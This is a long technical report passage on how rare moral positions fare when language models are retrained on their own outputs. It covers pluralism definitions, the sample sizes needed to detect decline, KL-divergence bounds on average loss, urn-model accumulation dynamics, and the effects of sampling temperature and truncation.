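*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people with different values. The paper is about models that serve a diverse public and does not discuss models that train on their own outputs, but its definitions make precise much of what it could mean for a position to survive.

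The weakest requirement for survival is that the model gives the position a probability above zero. All three kinds of pluralism require more than this, because almost any string of words would pass, including gibberish. A language model normally converts its internal scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. In the simple copying model from the start, the probability of the family answer could reach zero. A neural network would leave it a tiny probability, but if that is one in a billion, no user is likely to see the answer. Sampling methods that cut off unlikely words can reduce the chance to zero.

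A much stricter requirement is that the position keeps its original share of unprompted answers, the answers a model gives when nobody asks for a particular view. This corresponds to distributional pluralism, which means giving each response as often as some reference population does. For a training loop, the reference is the original data. Sorensen and colleagues point out that ordinary training on text encourages distributional pluralism, because the cross-entropy loss is lower when a model matches the proportions in its data. They also see a drawback, since harmful opinions appear at their usual frequency too.

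Standard measures of distributional pluralism can miss the loss of a rare position. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. If a position with a 1% share vanishes and another answer gains that share, the distance is 0.01. The best model in the benchmark had an average distance of 0.226 from the human distributions, so the loss of such a position would be hard to notice among much larger errors on the common answers.

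A position can also survive as one of several that the model mentions. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They suggest that researchers could apply the definition by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If that minimum were above 1%, a model could omit a position with 1% support and still count as Overton-pluralistic. The position might still qualify as reasonable based on evidence, but Sorensen and colleagues do not explain what counts as evidence for a moral view.

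The results of coverage tests depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1.0 would mean full coverage. Even if everyone had answered every question, a view held by 1% of participants would have had only about 12 supporters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whether success is defined by the judgements of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. A position that is very rare in a national sample may be the normal view in a religious community.

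The prompt also affects which views a model expresses. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks responses from a crowd into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

Availability on request is a different requirement, which corresponds to steerable pluralism. A model meets it if it can faithfully reflect a perspective when a user asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. They separate default behaviour from steerability and stress that neither determines the other. *POW* (2025) tests a version of availability on 28 models, using a political questionnaire to find the most extreme positions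 that each model can be brought to endorse.

Users have to know that a position exists before they can ask for it, so availability on request is less useful for a rare position. The wording of the request also affects what the test measures. If the prompt only mentions the dying patient and asks for an unusual view, the model has to supply the family answer itself, but if the prompt sets out the whole argument and asks for an essay, the model may only be paraphrasing it.

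The most demanding test is whether the model gives the position's own reasons. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined group risks "flattening" complex perspectives into stereotypes. For example, a well-known argument for antinatalism claims that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who misses out on it. A model that attributes antinatalism to a dislike of children has replaced this argument with a stereotype, and counting how often it gives the antinatalist answer would not reveal the change.

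A position can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the original text supported the family answer by arguing that relatives know best what the patient would have wanted. After several generations, a model might treat the answer as follows.

| Sense of survival | Nearest term in Sorensen and colleagues | What the model does | Does the family answer survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero probability | None | Gives the answer once in 10,000 replies | Yes |
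| Original share | Distributional pluralism | Gives it in 0.01% of unprompted replies, down from 1% | No |
| Mention | Overton pluralism | Lists only "yes" and "no" when asked for the main views | No |
| Availability on request | Steerable pluralism | Writes an essay for family choice when asked to | Yes |
| Own reasons | Part of faithful steering | Argues only that relatives pay the hospital bills | No |

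Experiments have found similar splits in real models. Meister and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to estimate how a group of people would answer survey questions. The models either stated the percentages directly or wrote out 30 individual answers as if sampling from the group. All five did worse at the second task, where their distance from the human answers was 9% to 44% larger. For Claude 3 Opus, it rose from 0.226 to 0.325. Part of the difference is unavoidable because 30 answers can only roughly approximate a distribution. But the team found a related problem when it told a model the bias of a coin and asked for one flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from those in the prompt, although it could state the bias correctly.

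These models are old, and newer ones may have a smaller gap. The result still shows that a model can encode how common an opinion is without producing it that often. Dierking and colleagues found a different gap in models they had trained to favour one side of a value dispute. Even when told to, some versions no longer chose the opposing side's option in a multiple-choice question, but they could still argue for that side in their own words.

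The three kinds of pluralism can also conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always lists all three answers to the question about the dying patient, the family answer appears in every reply, although its share in the original texts is only 1%. If the model instead gives one answer per reply and matches the original shares, 99 users in 100 never see the family answer.

In a training loop, the position's share of the text the model writes matters most, because only that text can enter the next dataset. An argument the model could write on request reaches the next model only if someone requests it and the result ends up in the training data. Passing mentions in lists do enter the data, but they include few of the reasons a later model would need to defend the position.

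### How many samples it takes to notice

Measuring a small share takes many samples. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that the answer is absent from n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a position has a 1% share of a model's replies, the chance that it appears in none of 300 samples is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a researcher draws 300 replies and finds no family answer, the true share could still be as high as 1%, where it started. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, the researcher would need about 3,000 replies with no family answer.

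Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, uses the same formula to describe what he calls an empty-tail artifact. When a study is too small to catch a rare event, its results can look exactly as if the event had stopped happening. His study, which was not about morality, had this problem. Three small language models repeatedly used a software tool that failed at a set rate, and Mao measured how much they wrote about each failure. He expected the explanations to get shorter once failures became extremely rare.

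At the three lowest rates, between one failure in 1,000 trials and one in 10,000, he ran 90 sequences of 50 trials each, and none contained a failure. Even at the highest of these rates, a sequence had a 95% chance of containing none. The missing data at first looked like the collapse he had predicted. He then repeated those runs with one guaranteed failure in each and found that models required to explain every failure immediately still wrote 17 to 19 words on average.

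Mao recommends checking how many events a study actually observed before drawing conclusions from a curve. His other remedy, forcing the event to happen, works less well for moral positions. A researcher can make a model produce the family answer by asking for it, but this doesn't measure how often the answer appears in unprompted replies.

Detecting a decline takes even more samples than detecting an absence. Suppose a researcher compares the first model with a later one, and the later model gives a position half as often. The usual formula for the number of samples needed from each model is

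n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The results, rounded, are:

| Share in the first model | Share in the later model | Samples needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
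| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Even with 4,700 samples from each model, the researcher would be comparing about 47 family answers with about 23. These figures assume no labeling errors. If the person or program that labels the replies wrongly counts 1% of the other replies as family answers, the measured shares become about 2% and 1.5%, and the number of samples needed rises to about 11,000.

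Researchers can sometimes use fewer samples per question. If a question is multiple-choice and they have access to the model's probabilities, they can read the probability of each option directly, without sampling. This doesn't work for open answers, because a model can express one position in many ways and may commit to it only at the end of a long reply. Researchers can also pool many questions. A few dozen samples on each of a hundred questions could show that positions that each appear in about 1% of replies are declining as a group, though not which ones. A study that samples a few hundred replies to one question and finds no change in rare positions provides very little evidence about whether they declined.

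### Whether rare positions deserve to survive

One objection to this counting is that some rare positions ought to fade. Few people today defend slavery, and it would be odd to praise a training method for keeping their arguments as common as they were in the original data. Sorensen and colleagues share some of this concern. They allow developers to exclude answers from the Overton window on grounds such as safety, and accept that developers may not want users to steer a model towards hate speech. They also warn that presenting every view side by side can create a false balance between strong and weak positions.

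When a position fades as a side effect of training, nobody has judged that it deserves to. If the family answer and a defence of slavery each make up one in a hundred texts on their own questions, random sampling is equally likely to lose either. Rarity is a poor guide to merit, and opposition to slavery was once a minority view in many countries. Joseph Meaney, an ethicist at the National Catholic Bioethics Center, objected to measuring ethics by polls because "what is right is not necessarily popular", as Catholic World Report quotes him. If a position disappears because a sample happened to miss it, there is no decision for others to contest. A developer who wants to exclude a position can instead filter it from the data or train the model to reject it, and other people can then examine that decision and argue against it.

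The reply does not show that every position should keep exactly its original share. That share depends on who wrote the original texts and how much they wrote, so it no more reflects considered judgement than the accidents of sampling do. It is useful as a baseline because a departure from it shows that training has changed the balance between positions, whether or not the change is welcome. Someone who thinks the family answer deserves consideration, however few people defend it, has more reason to care whether the model mentions it and explains the reasons for it accurately than whether it appears in exactly 1% of replies.

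## Whether bounded average loss implies that a rare position survives

A bound on a model's average loss limits how far a rare moral position's share of the model's output can fall. But with the bounds that language models can realistically meet, this limit is so close to zero that readers might never see the position again.

### From average loss to a single position

The quantity that connects average loss to shares is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let P(x) be the probability of a document x in the original data and Q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The KL divergence is the average of

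ln(P(x) / Q(x))

over documents drawn from the original data. It is zero when the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise. It also equals the model's excess loss per document, meaning the gap between its average loss and the lowest average loss that any model could achieve. That minimum is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.

The data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe as folklore knowledge, holds that transforming data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. Sorting documents into those that express a moral position and those that do not is one such transformation. If the position's true share is e and its share in the model is q, the excess loss per document is therefore at least

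e·ln(e/q) + (1 − e)·ln((1 − e)/(1 − q)).

Here e is the share, not the constant 2.718. The first term is the extra loss on documents that express the position, weighted by how common they are. The second term is negative when the position has faded, because the model gives the freed probability to the other documents and predicts them slightly better. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also cover graded labels, where a labeller who is unsure whether a text defends a position can score it 0.5. The inequality still holds with average scores in place of shares.

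The worked figures that follow are original calculations, not published results, except where a source is named.

### The cost of a vanished position

Suppose every document is 500 tokens long and discusses whether the doctor may lie to the dying patient, and 1% of them give the family answer. The best possible model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, or a perplexity of 20.0855. A later model writes each kind of document as well as the best possible model does, but gives the family answer too rarely. Because its only error is in how often it gives each answer, its excess loss equals the minimum in the formula.

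| Share of the family answer in the model | Excess loss per document, in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 20.0855 |
| 0.5% | 0.0019 | 20.0856 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 20.0861 |
| 0.0001% | 0.082 | 20.0888 |

In the last row, the answer appears in one reply in a million, down from one in a hundred. The loss has risen by less than 0.0002 nats per token, which would not show in a table that reports losses to two decimal places.

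Halving the rare position's share raises the average loss only slightly, because the model's predictions get worse only where a document reveals its answer. Once a document has begun to argue that the family should decide, the model predicts the rest as well as before. That one increase in loss is averaged over 500 tokens, and it occurs in only one document in a hundred. Lower loss on the other documents also offsets most of the increase. The family documents add 0.0069 nats to the average loss per document, and the others subtract 0.0050.

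Halving the share of a rarer position raises the average loss even less. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of a different field that uses the same formula, gives an upper bound which implies that halving a small share e raises the loss by at most about e/2 nats per document when nothing else is wrong. The actual increase is about 0.19e, so it is a tenth as large for a position with a share of 0.1% as for one with a share of 1%.

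The example overstates how much the loss would rise, because a real test set covers many subjects. If one document in 10,000 discusses the dying patient, the family answer's fall to one reply in a million adds only 0.000008 nats to the average loss per document. A test set of 100,000 documents would contain about ten on the question, and probably none would give the family answer. In that case the measured loss would not show that the answer had disappeared, even if the model gave it a probability of zero.

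The excess loss would still be small even if collapse shrank all rare positions together. If rare answers of all kinds make up 20% of the texts on every question and the model halves the frequency of each, the excess loss is 0.044 nats per document, and perplexity rises from 20.0855 to 20.0873. Two runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds would probably differ by more than that.

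### What a bound does rule out

Bounded excess loss does exclude complete disappearance. As q approaches zero, ln(e/q) grows without limit, so a model with a finite excess loss cannot give the position a probability of exactly zero. The second term in the formula is never lower than −e. If the excess loss is at most B nats per document, it follows that

q ≥ e·exp(−B/e − 1).

If B holds for every generation, so does this floor, and the share cannot drift towards zero as the loop continues. That is a real advantage over replace, where an item that misses one sample can be gone for good. But the floor falls exponentially as B grows. For a position with a true share of 1%, it takes these values:

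| Excess loss per document | Excess loss per token | Lowest share the formula guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.00002 nats | 0.14% |
| 0.1 nats | 0.0002 nats | 0.00002% |
| 1 nat | 0.002 nats | about 10⁻⁴⁴% |
| 5 nats | 0.01 nats | about 10⁻²¹⁸% |

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token would be very good for a language model, but the lower bound it gives on a rare position's share is meaningless. In the OPT experiment, the runs that kept 10% of the original data ended with a test loss 0.08 nats per token higher than the first model's, which Shumailov and colleagues considered minor. Over 500 tokens, that adds up to about 40 nats, roughly 20,000 times the excess loss from halving the share of a 1% position.

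The theory of accumulation does not give a tighter bound, because it limits later errors only relative to the first model's error. If the first model's loss is 0.1 nats per token above the minimum, the π²/6 result allows an excess of 82 nats per document. The guaranteed share of a position that started at 1% is then below 10^-3500. A developer would need an excess loss below 0.0019 nats per document, or about four millionths of a nat per token, to guarantee from average loss alone that the position keeps at least half its original share.

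An example in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows how badly a model's output can degrade while its loss rises by less than 5 nats. The example is an image model that draws from a good model 1% of the time and produces white noise the other 99%. It gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. According to the paper, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats on small colour photographs. The same construction with the 500-token documents would raise perplexity from 20.09 to at most 20.27, although 99 documents in 100 would be gibberish.

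Anyone who read such a model's output would notice the gibberish, so nobody would release it. But a model that has stopped giving the family answer still writes fluent, sensible text, so a reader who does not already know that answer has no reason to notice it is missing.

### Why Pinsker's inequality does not help

Pinsker's inequality is a common way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities. In the form given in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, it implies that the excess loss is at least 2(e − q)², so

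|e − q| ≤ √(B/2).

With B = 0.1, Pinsker's inequality allows the share in the model to differ from the true share by up to 22 percentage points. A position that half the texts express must therefore keep a share above 27%. For a position with a 1% share, the permitted range includes zero. The inequality rules out the loss of such a position only if B is below 0.0002 nats per document.

Pinsker's inequality, like total variation distance, uses absolute differences, which are tiny for rare positions, whereas KL divergence depends on ratios and becomes infinite when a share falls to zero. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a simple proof of Ordentlich and Weinberger's (2005) refinement, which replaces the factor 2 with ln(1/q) whenever that is larger. This version does rule out a share of zero, but at B = 0.1 its lower bound for a 1% position is about exp(−1000), far below the 0.00002% from the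 exact formula.

### Why training may do better than the floor

A floor describes the worst case, and ordinary training may preserve rare texts much better than the floor guarantees. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of when a language model makes rare but good answers probable enough that someone who draws N answers and keeps the best will find one. To measure this, they defined the coverage profile, the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution.

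Chen and colleagues prove that this probability is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1). If a model makes every document that expresses a 1% position N times too rare, their bound gives the same floor as above. They also show that the bound is tight for a worst-case pair of models, so improving it requires more assumptions about how the model learned.

With such an assumption, they prove that coverage can improve faster with more data than KL divergence does. The proof uses the fact that if a model gives a training text less than 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that text is more than ln N above the loss under the true distribution. A model that does this to many texts fits the data too badly for training to select it. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence grew with the length of the answers while coverage stayed about the same.

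This mechanism favours accumulation, because the original texts stay in the pool and a model that fits them poorly still incurs a penalty. But it does not determine whether a particular position survives, because coverage is measured as a fraction of all texts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an event so rare that the training data may contain no example of it. If there is none, the fitted model gives the event a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. The coverage error, however, is no larger than the event's own probability, so their analysis ignores the event. By this standard, a model that has completely lost the family answer has a coverage error of 1%, which most developers would accept.

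In the same graph-reasoning experiments, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. A real network can therefore improve its average loss while handling rare answers worse, at least on an artificial task.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* offers contrary evidence in favor of trusting average loss, which moved together with general variety in its language-model runs. With 10% real data, test perplexity kept falling with each iteration, and the variety and entropy of the output stayed close to those of runs on real data alone. With no real data, all three measures deteriorated. The paper nevertheless calls perplexity "only an indirect measure of distributional alignment".

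### Losing the arguments rather than the share

A model can also keep giving a rare answer at its usual rate while arguing for it less and less competently. If its loss rises by 1 nat per token on the 1% of texts that defend the family answer, its perplexity on those texts rises from 20 to 55. Across all texts, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token, and perplexity rises from 20.09 to 20.29.

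This is much easier to detect than a falling share, but a gain of about 0.01 nats per token on the other 99% of texts would offset it and leave the average unchanged. In the main GPT-2 run on TinyStories, accumulation lowered the average loss by 0.08 nats, eight times as much as the hypothetical damage would have raised it.

Researchers have found that average loss can hide poor performance on a minority of the data even when models don't train on their own outputs. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) reports that a model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43 on them. The loss on reviews was 0.30 nats per token higher, but this would add only 0.03 to the average over a test set with the same mixture. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) cites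 several earlier studies in which training for the best average produced models that did poorly on minority subpopulations.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English text and code, instead of relying on a single average. The paper compared six models with one billion parameters each and found that those trained only on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, had unusual gaps in many domains. It also found that the most common strings in the vocabulary dominate the loss. Even a benchmark this detailed would probably miss the family answer, because it groups texts by the kind of language they contain and averages over the different positions within each group.

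### Why tail risk is a weak alarm

Tail risk is computed on rare texts alone, so common texts don't dilute it. This makes it a good test of whether a model can still write a rare argument, but it is much less sensitive to a fall in how often the model gives that argument. In the 500-token example, where only the shares are wrong, the loss on family-answer documents changes as follows.

| Share in the model | Added loss per family-answer document | Added loss per token | Perplexity on family-answer documents |
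|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 20.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.69 nats | 0.0014 nats | 20.11 |
| 0.1% | 2.30 nats | 0.0046 nats | 20.18 |
| 0.0001% | 9.21 nats | 0.0184 nats | 20.46 |

When a model gives an answer 10,000 times less often than it should, its perplexity on texts that defend that answer rises by less than 2%. The added loss is ln(e/q), so each halving of q adds 0.69 nats, however rare the position already is. Averaging this loss over a document's tokens makes it almost as hard to detect as averaging over documents did. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites a related finding by Fang and colleagues (2025), who argue that useful signal may vanish when perplexity averages over thousands of tokens.

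Noise could easily hide the increase in loss from halving the share of documents that defend the family answer. Suppose a researcher has 100 such documents, all held out from training, and the difference between two models' losses varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per token. The standard error of the average difference is 0.002, larger than the 0.0014 that halving the share would add. The researcher would also have to sort through about 10,000 documents on the same question to find those 100.

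This assumes the researcher has chosen the texts by what they argue. Choosing them by low probability, as tail risk measures usually do, would mix rare opinions with odd wording. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* describes a similar problem with training methods that concentrate on the worst-predicted text. These methods select the hardest and most unusual sentences and favour inherently unpredictable topics over topics where the model could improve. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* avoids needing labels by guarding against the worst result for any subpopulation above a chosen minimum size. A moral position held in one text in a hundred on one question could easily be smaller than that minimum, and its texts need not be hard to predict.

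Replacing the average with another summary statistic would not help much either. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) recommends the median loss as a measure of typical tokens and the 95th percentile as a monitor of the tail, because a few tokens with very high loss can dominate the mean. But when a position is vanishing, those few tokens are the evidence of it. If each family-answer document reveals its position in a single token, the affected tokens are one in 50,000 of the example's test set. Their loss could rise from 4.6 nats to 14 without changing the median or the 95th percentile, while the mean would rise slightly.

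### What flat loss on the rare texts would show

Loss measured separately on texts that express a rare position is still much better evidence of survival than average loss. Let T be the model's excess loss per document on those texts alone. Then

q ≥ e·exp(−T).

This floor depends on T, whereas the earlier one depended on B/e, which is a hundred times B for a position with a 1% share. An excess of 5 nats per document gave a meaningless floor when it was an average over all documents. If the excess is 5 nats on the family-answer documents alone, the answer must keep a share of at least 0.007%. That allows the answer to become 148 times rarer, which may still be a severe decline, but it rules out anything close to disappearance.

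The best argument for inferring survival from loss therefore starts with a held-out set of texts that defend the position in its own terms. If loss on these texts stays flat over many generations of accumulation, the model can still continue such a text, including its reasons, when the context calls for it. Theis and colleagues give the mathematical grounds for this with a model that mixes a good image model with a much larger share of noise. Given part of a real image, the mixture fills in the rest almost as well as the good model would, because the visible part is far more probable under the good model than under the noise.

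The same reasoning applies to a rare argument. Suppose the family answer's share has fallen to one in a million, and each token of an argument for it is on average 0.5 nats more probable if the writer holds that view. After 28 such tokens, the model gives the view about the same probability as all the others combined. After 40, the odds are nearly 500 to 1 in its favour. Someone who opened with two sentences of the argument would get a competent continuation, but someone who only asked what the doctor should do would have a one in a million chance of getting the family answer. Flat loss is therefore good evidence that the model can still continue a position when the prompt starts arguing for it, but weak evidence that the position keeps its original share.

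Researchers cannot measure T directly because, as Chen and colleagues point out, KL divergence depends on the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows. In practice, a researcher would compare the later model with the first one. A general improvement in the model's prose could then hide a decline in the rare position. Measuring the loss on similar texts that defend the common answers would partly solve this problem. If the loss falls on those texts but stays flat on the texts that defend the rare position, the rare position has declined relative to the common ones.

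Counting how often a position appears in the model's output would measure its share directly, but it can miss a loss of substance. In an image experiment in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026), a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, although the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. A study of rare moral positions would therefore need to measure both how often a position appears and how much of its substance remains.

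## How a rare position's share changes as data accumulate

Average loss is a poor guide to what happens to a rare moral position, so it helps to track the position's share of the training data from one generation to the next. If each model expresses positions in proportion to its training data, accumulating data protects a rare position well, provided the original data contain it. But if models express the position even slightly less often than it appears in their training data, its share keeps falling for as long as models train on their own outputs.

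The calculations below use a simple model of the training loop. The original data contain n texts on one moral question, each generation adds n more, and every text expresses exactly one position. Each language model learns each position's share of its training data perfectly. Results without a named source were calculated for this report.

### Faithful sampling when each generation replaces the last

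Under faithful sampling, each position's share of the new texts equals, on average, its share of the training data. But the family answer in the dying patient example still has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing under replace. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same kind of result for a simple model of next-word prediction.

How long a position lasts depends on how many original texts express it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that if C original texts express it, the chance that it is still present after k rounds of sampling is at least

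1 − exp(−C/k).

A sharper version of their bound gives these minimum chances of survival:

| Original texts with the position | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that such simple models forget slowly, because the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data. Common words therefore last a long time, but a position with a single original text has only about an even chance of lasting two rounds.

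### Accumulation as an urn

When the original texts stay in the pool, the loop resembles Pólya's urn, a classic probability problem in which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Here the texts are the balls and the positions are the colours, and each generation makes all n draws before it adds n new texts.

Let Sₜ be the position's share of the pool after t batches, counting the original data as the first, and let Bₜ₊₁ be its share of the next batch. Then

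Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + (Bₜ₊₁ − Sₜ)/(t + 1).

Faithful sampling makes Bₜ₊₁ equal to Sₜ on average, so the expected share stays constant, just as it does under replace. But the random steps shrink as the pool grows, as they did in linear regression. Each new batch adds about Sₜ(1 − Sₜ)/(n(t + 1)²) to the variance, and the sum of these additions is finite. If the original texts are a random sample from a source in which the position has share p, the long-run variance is

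p(1 − p) × [1 − sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)],

or about p(1 − p)π²/(6n) when n is large. Kazdan and colleagues found the same factor for bell curves.

When data accumulate, a position with a 1% share on a question with 1,000 original texts has a long-run standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, or 40% of the share itself. Random variation in the first sample alone would give 31%, so continuing the training loop indefinitely adds little to the initial uncertainty. When each generation's data replace the previous data, the standard deviation reaches about 100% of the share after only ten generations.

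When data accumulate, a position with even one original text also has a long-run share above zero with probability one. That text leads, on average, to one direct copy of its position in the second batch, half a copy in the third, a third of a copy in the fourth, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so copies keep appearing, and once there are many, random sampling can no longer move the share far. Among the 100 texts on the dying patient, the chance that no synthetic text has repeated the family answer is 37% after one round, 5% after ten and 0.6% after 100.

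This result is the strongest theoretical reason to think that the accumulation results extend to rare positions. It concerns the share itself, and it holds even for a position with a single text, where Dey and Donoho's large-sample theorem gives no guarantee. The share of such a position is still quite uncertain. If one of 100 original texts gives the family answer, the standard deviation of its long-run share is about 80% of its starting share, so the share could easily halve or double. If the original sample missed the position, later generations cannot add it.

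Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse the same process for a model that chooses among a fixed list of options. They also find that accumulation leaves the expected shares unchanged, and the variance recursion in their proof gives the urn formula when all batches are the same size. The theorem as printed has a slightly different second term. They prove that the total squared error stays below 1 + π²/6, or about 2.6, times the first model's error. The urn formula gives a tighter limit of just under 1.65 times.

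Their simulations with 50 options agree with this. When all new data came from the models and earlier data stayed in the pool, the error rose and then levelled off. The plateau was lower when the batches grew faster, but it always stayed above the first model's error. But this error is the sum of the squared errors for all the options, and common options dominate it. In the dying patient example, the family answer would contribute only about 5% of the total.

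Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2 model on 1,000 film plots from Wikipedia and added 1,000 synthetic plots in each round. Its perplexity on 500 other plots did not improve, but it did not get much worse. This is further evidence only about average loss, because they did not track any particular kind of plot.

### Smaller samples and fresh human text

If each model trains on a random sample of n texts from the growing pool, the rare position's share of the pool still settles. In the example with 1,000 texts per generation, sampling raises the long-run standard deviation of the pool's share from 40% to about 44% of the share. For an individual model's share, the figure is about 54%, because the model's own sample adds random variation.

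Seddik and colleagues simulated something close to this accumulate-subsample loop. The original distribution had 52 possible options, and each generation learned from ten samples, each drawn from a randomly chosen earlier stage of the loop. Only one of 100 runs collapsed totally within 500 generations, meaning that a single option had all the probability. When models learned only from the most recent few generations, total collapse came later than under replace but still happened. However, a model trained on ten samples can learn at most ten options, so every model in the experiment lacked at least 42 of the 52. A run can therefore avoid total collapse and still lose a particular rare option.

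A developer could instead keep adding new human text. Borkar (2025) proves in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* that if an outside source supplies a constant proportion of the data, however small, the long-run average stays at the original distribution, with extra noise around it.

According to a formula from Bakshi and Chakraborty, if 10% of each new dataset comes from people, the rest comes from the latest model and older data are discarded, the error settles at about 5.2 times the first model's error when n = 1,000. For the 1% position, the standard deviation is then 72% of its share, compared with 40% when data accumulate without any new human text. Unlike stored text, however, fresh text can contain positions that the first sample missed. If the datasets grow without limit, any constant proportion of fresh text eventually reduces the error to zero.

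### When models under-produce the position

Now suppose that each model produces the position at a fraction c of its share in the training data. With c = 0.5, a position that makes up 1% of the training texts appears in 0.5% of the new ones. Under replace, each generation multiplies the share by c. Under accumulate, the average share follows

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ × (t + c)/(t + 1).

When c is below one, every factor is below one, and over many generations the share falls roughly as t to the power −(1 − c). The table gives the percentage of the original share that remains in each generation's training data.

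| Generation | Replace, c = 0.5 | Accumulate, c = 0.9 | Accumulate, c = 0.5 | Accumulate, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 82% | 35% | 10% |
| 100 | practically none | 66% | 11% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 52% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Accumulation greatly slows the decline but does not stop it. The original texts make up an ever smaller part of the pool, and the new texts do not contain the position often enough to offset this dilution. With c = 0, the models never write the position, so its share falls only because the original texts are diluted. Readers see even less of the position than the table suggests, because a model's output contains only c times the share in its training data. With c = 0.5, the tenth model produces the position at about 18% of its original rate.

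Producing more synthetic text does not help when a developer's sampling settings make a position rarer. If the settings halve the position's frequency, they do so whether the model generates a thousand texts or a million. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves that when an estimate is substantially biased, the training sets must grow faster than for an unbiased estimate to avoid collapse, but larger training sets work only for a bias that shrinks as samples get larger.

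A steady supply of human text does put a floor under the share. Suppose that a proportion h of each new batch comes from people who still express the position at its original share. The position's share of the pool then approaches

h / (1 − (1 − h)c)

times its original value. With c = 0.5, the pool keeps a third of the original share if 20% of the new text is human, and two-thirds if half of it is.

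### Temperature, truncation and wording

Ordinary sampling settings can make c much smaller than 0.5. A temperature of 0.7 raises every probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to add up to one. If a single token decides between a 1% answer and a 99% answer, the rare answer drops to 0.14%, so c is 0.14. In the three-answer dying patient example, the family answer drops from 1% to 0.16% and the "yes" answer drops from 9% to 3.6%.

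The fraction also gets smaller as the position becomes rarer. At the same temperature, a model gives a 0.1% answer about 5% as often as it appears in the training data. If c starts at 0.14 for the 1% position and keeps falling in this way, accumulation leaves about 13% of the position's original share in the training data at generation 10 and about 1.5% at generation 100, only slightly more than if the models never produced it. At the temperature of 0.3 used in some of the TinyStories runs, a model would have produced a 1% option about twice in ten million outputs.

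Truncation can remove a position completely. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, it would keep "no" (0.90) and "yes" (0.09) and never produce the family answer.

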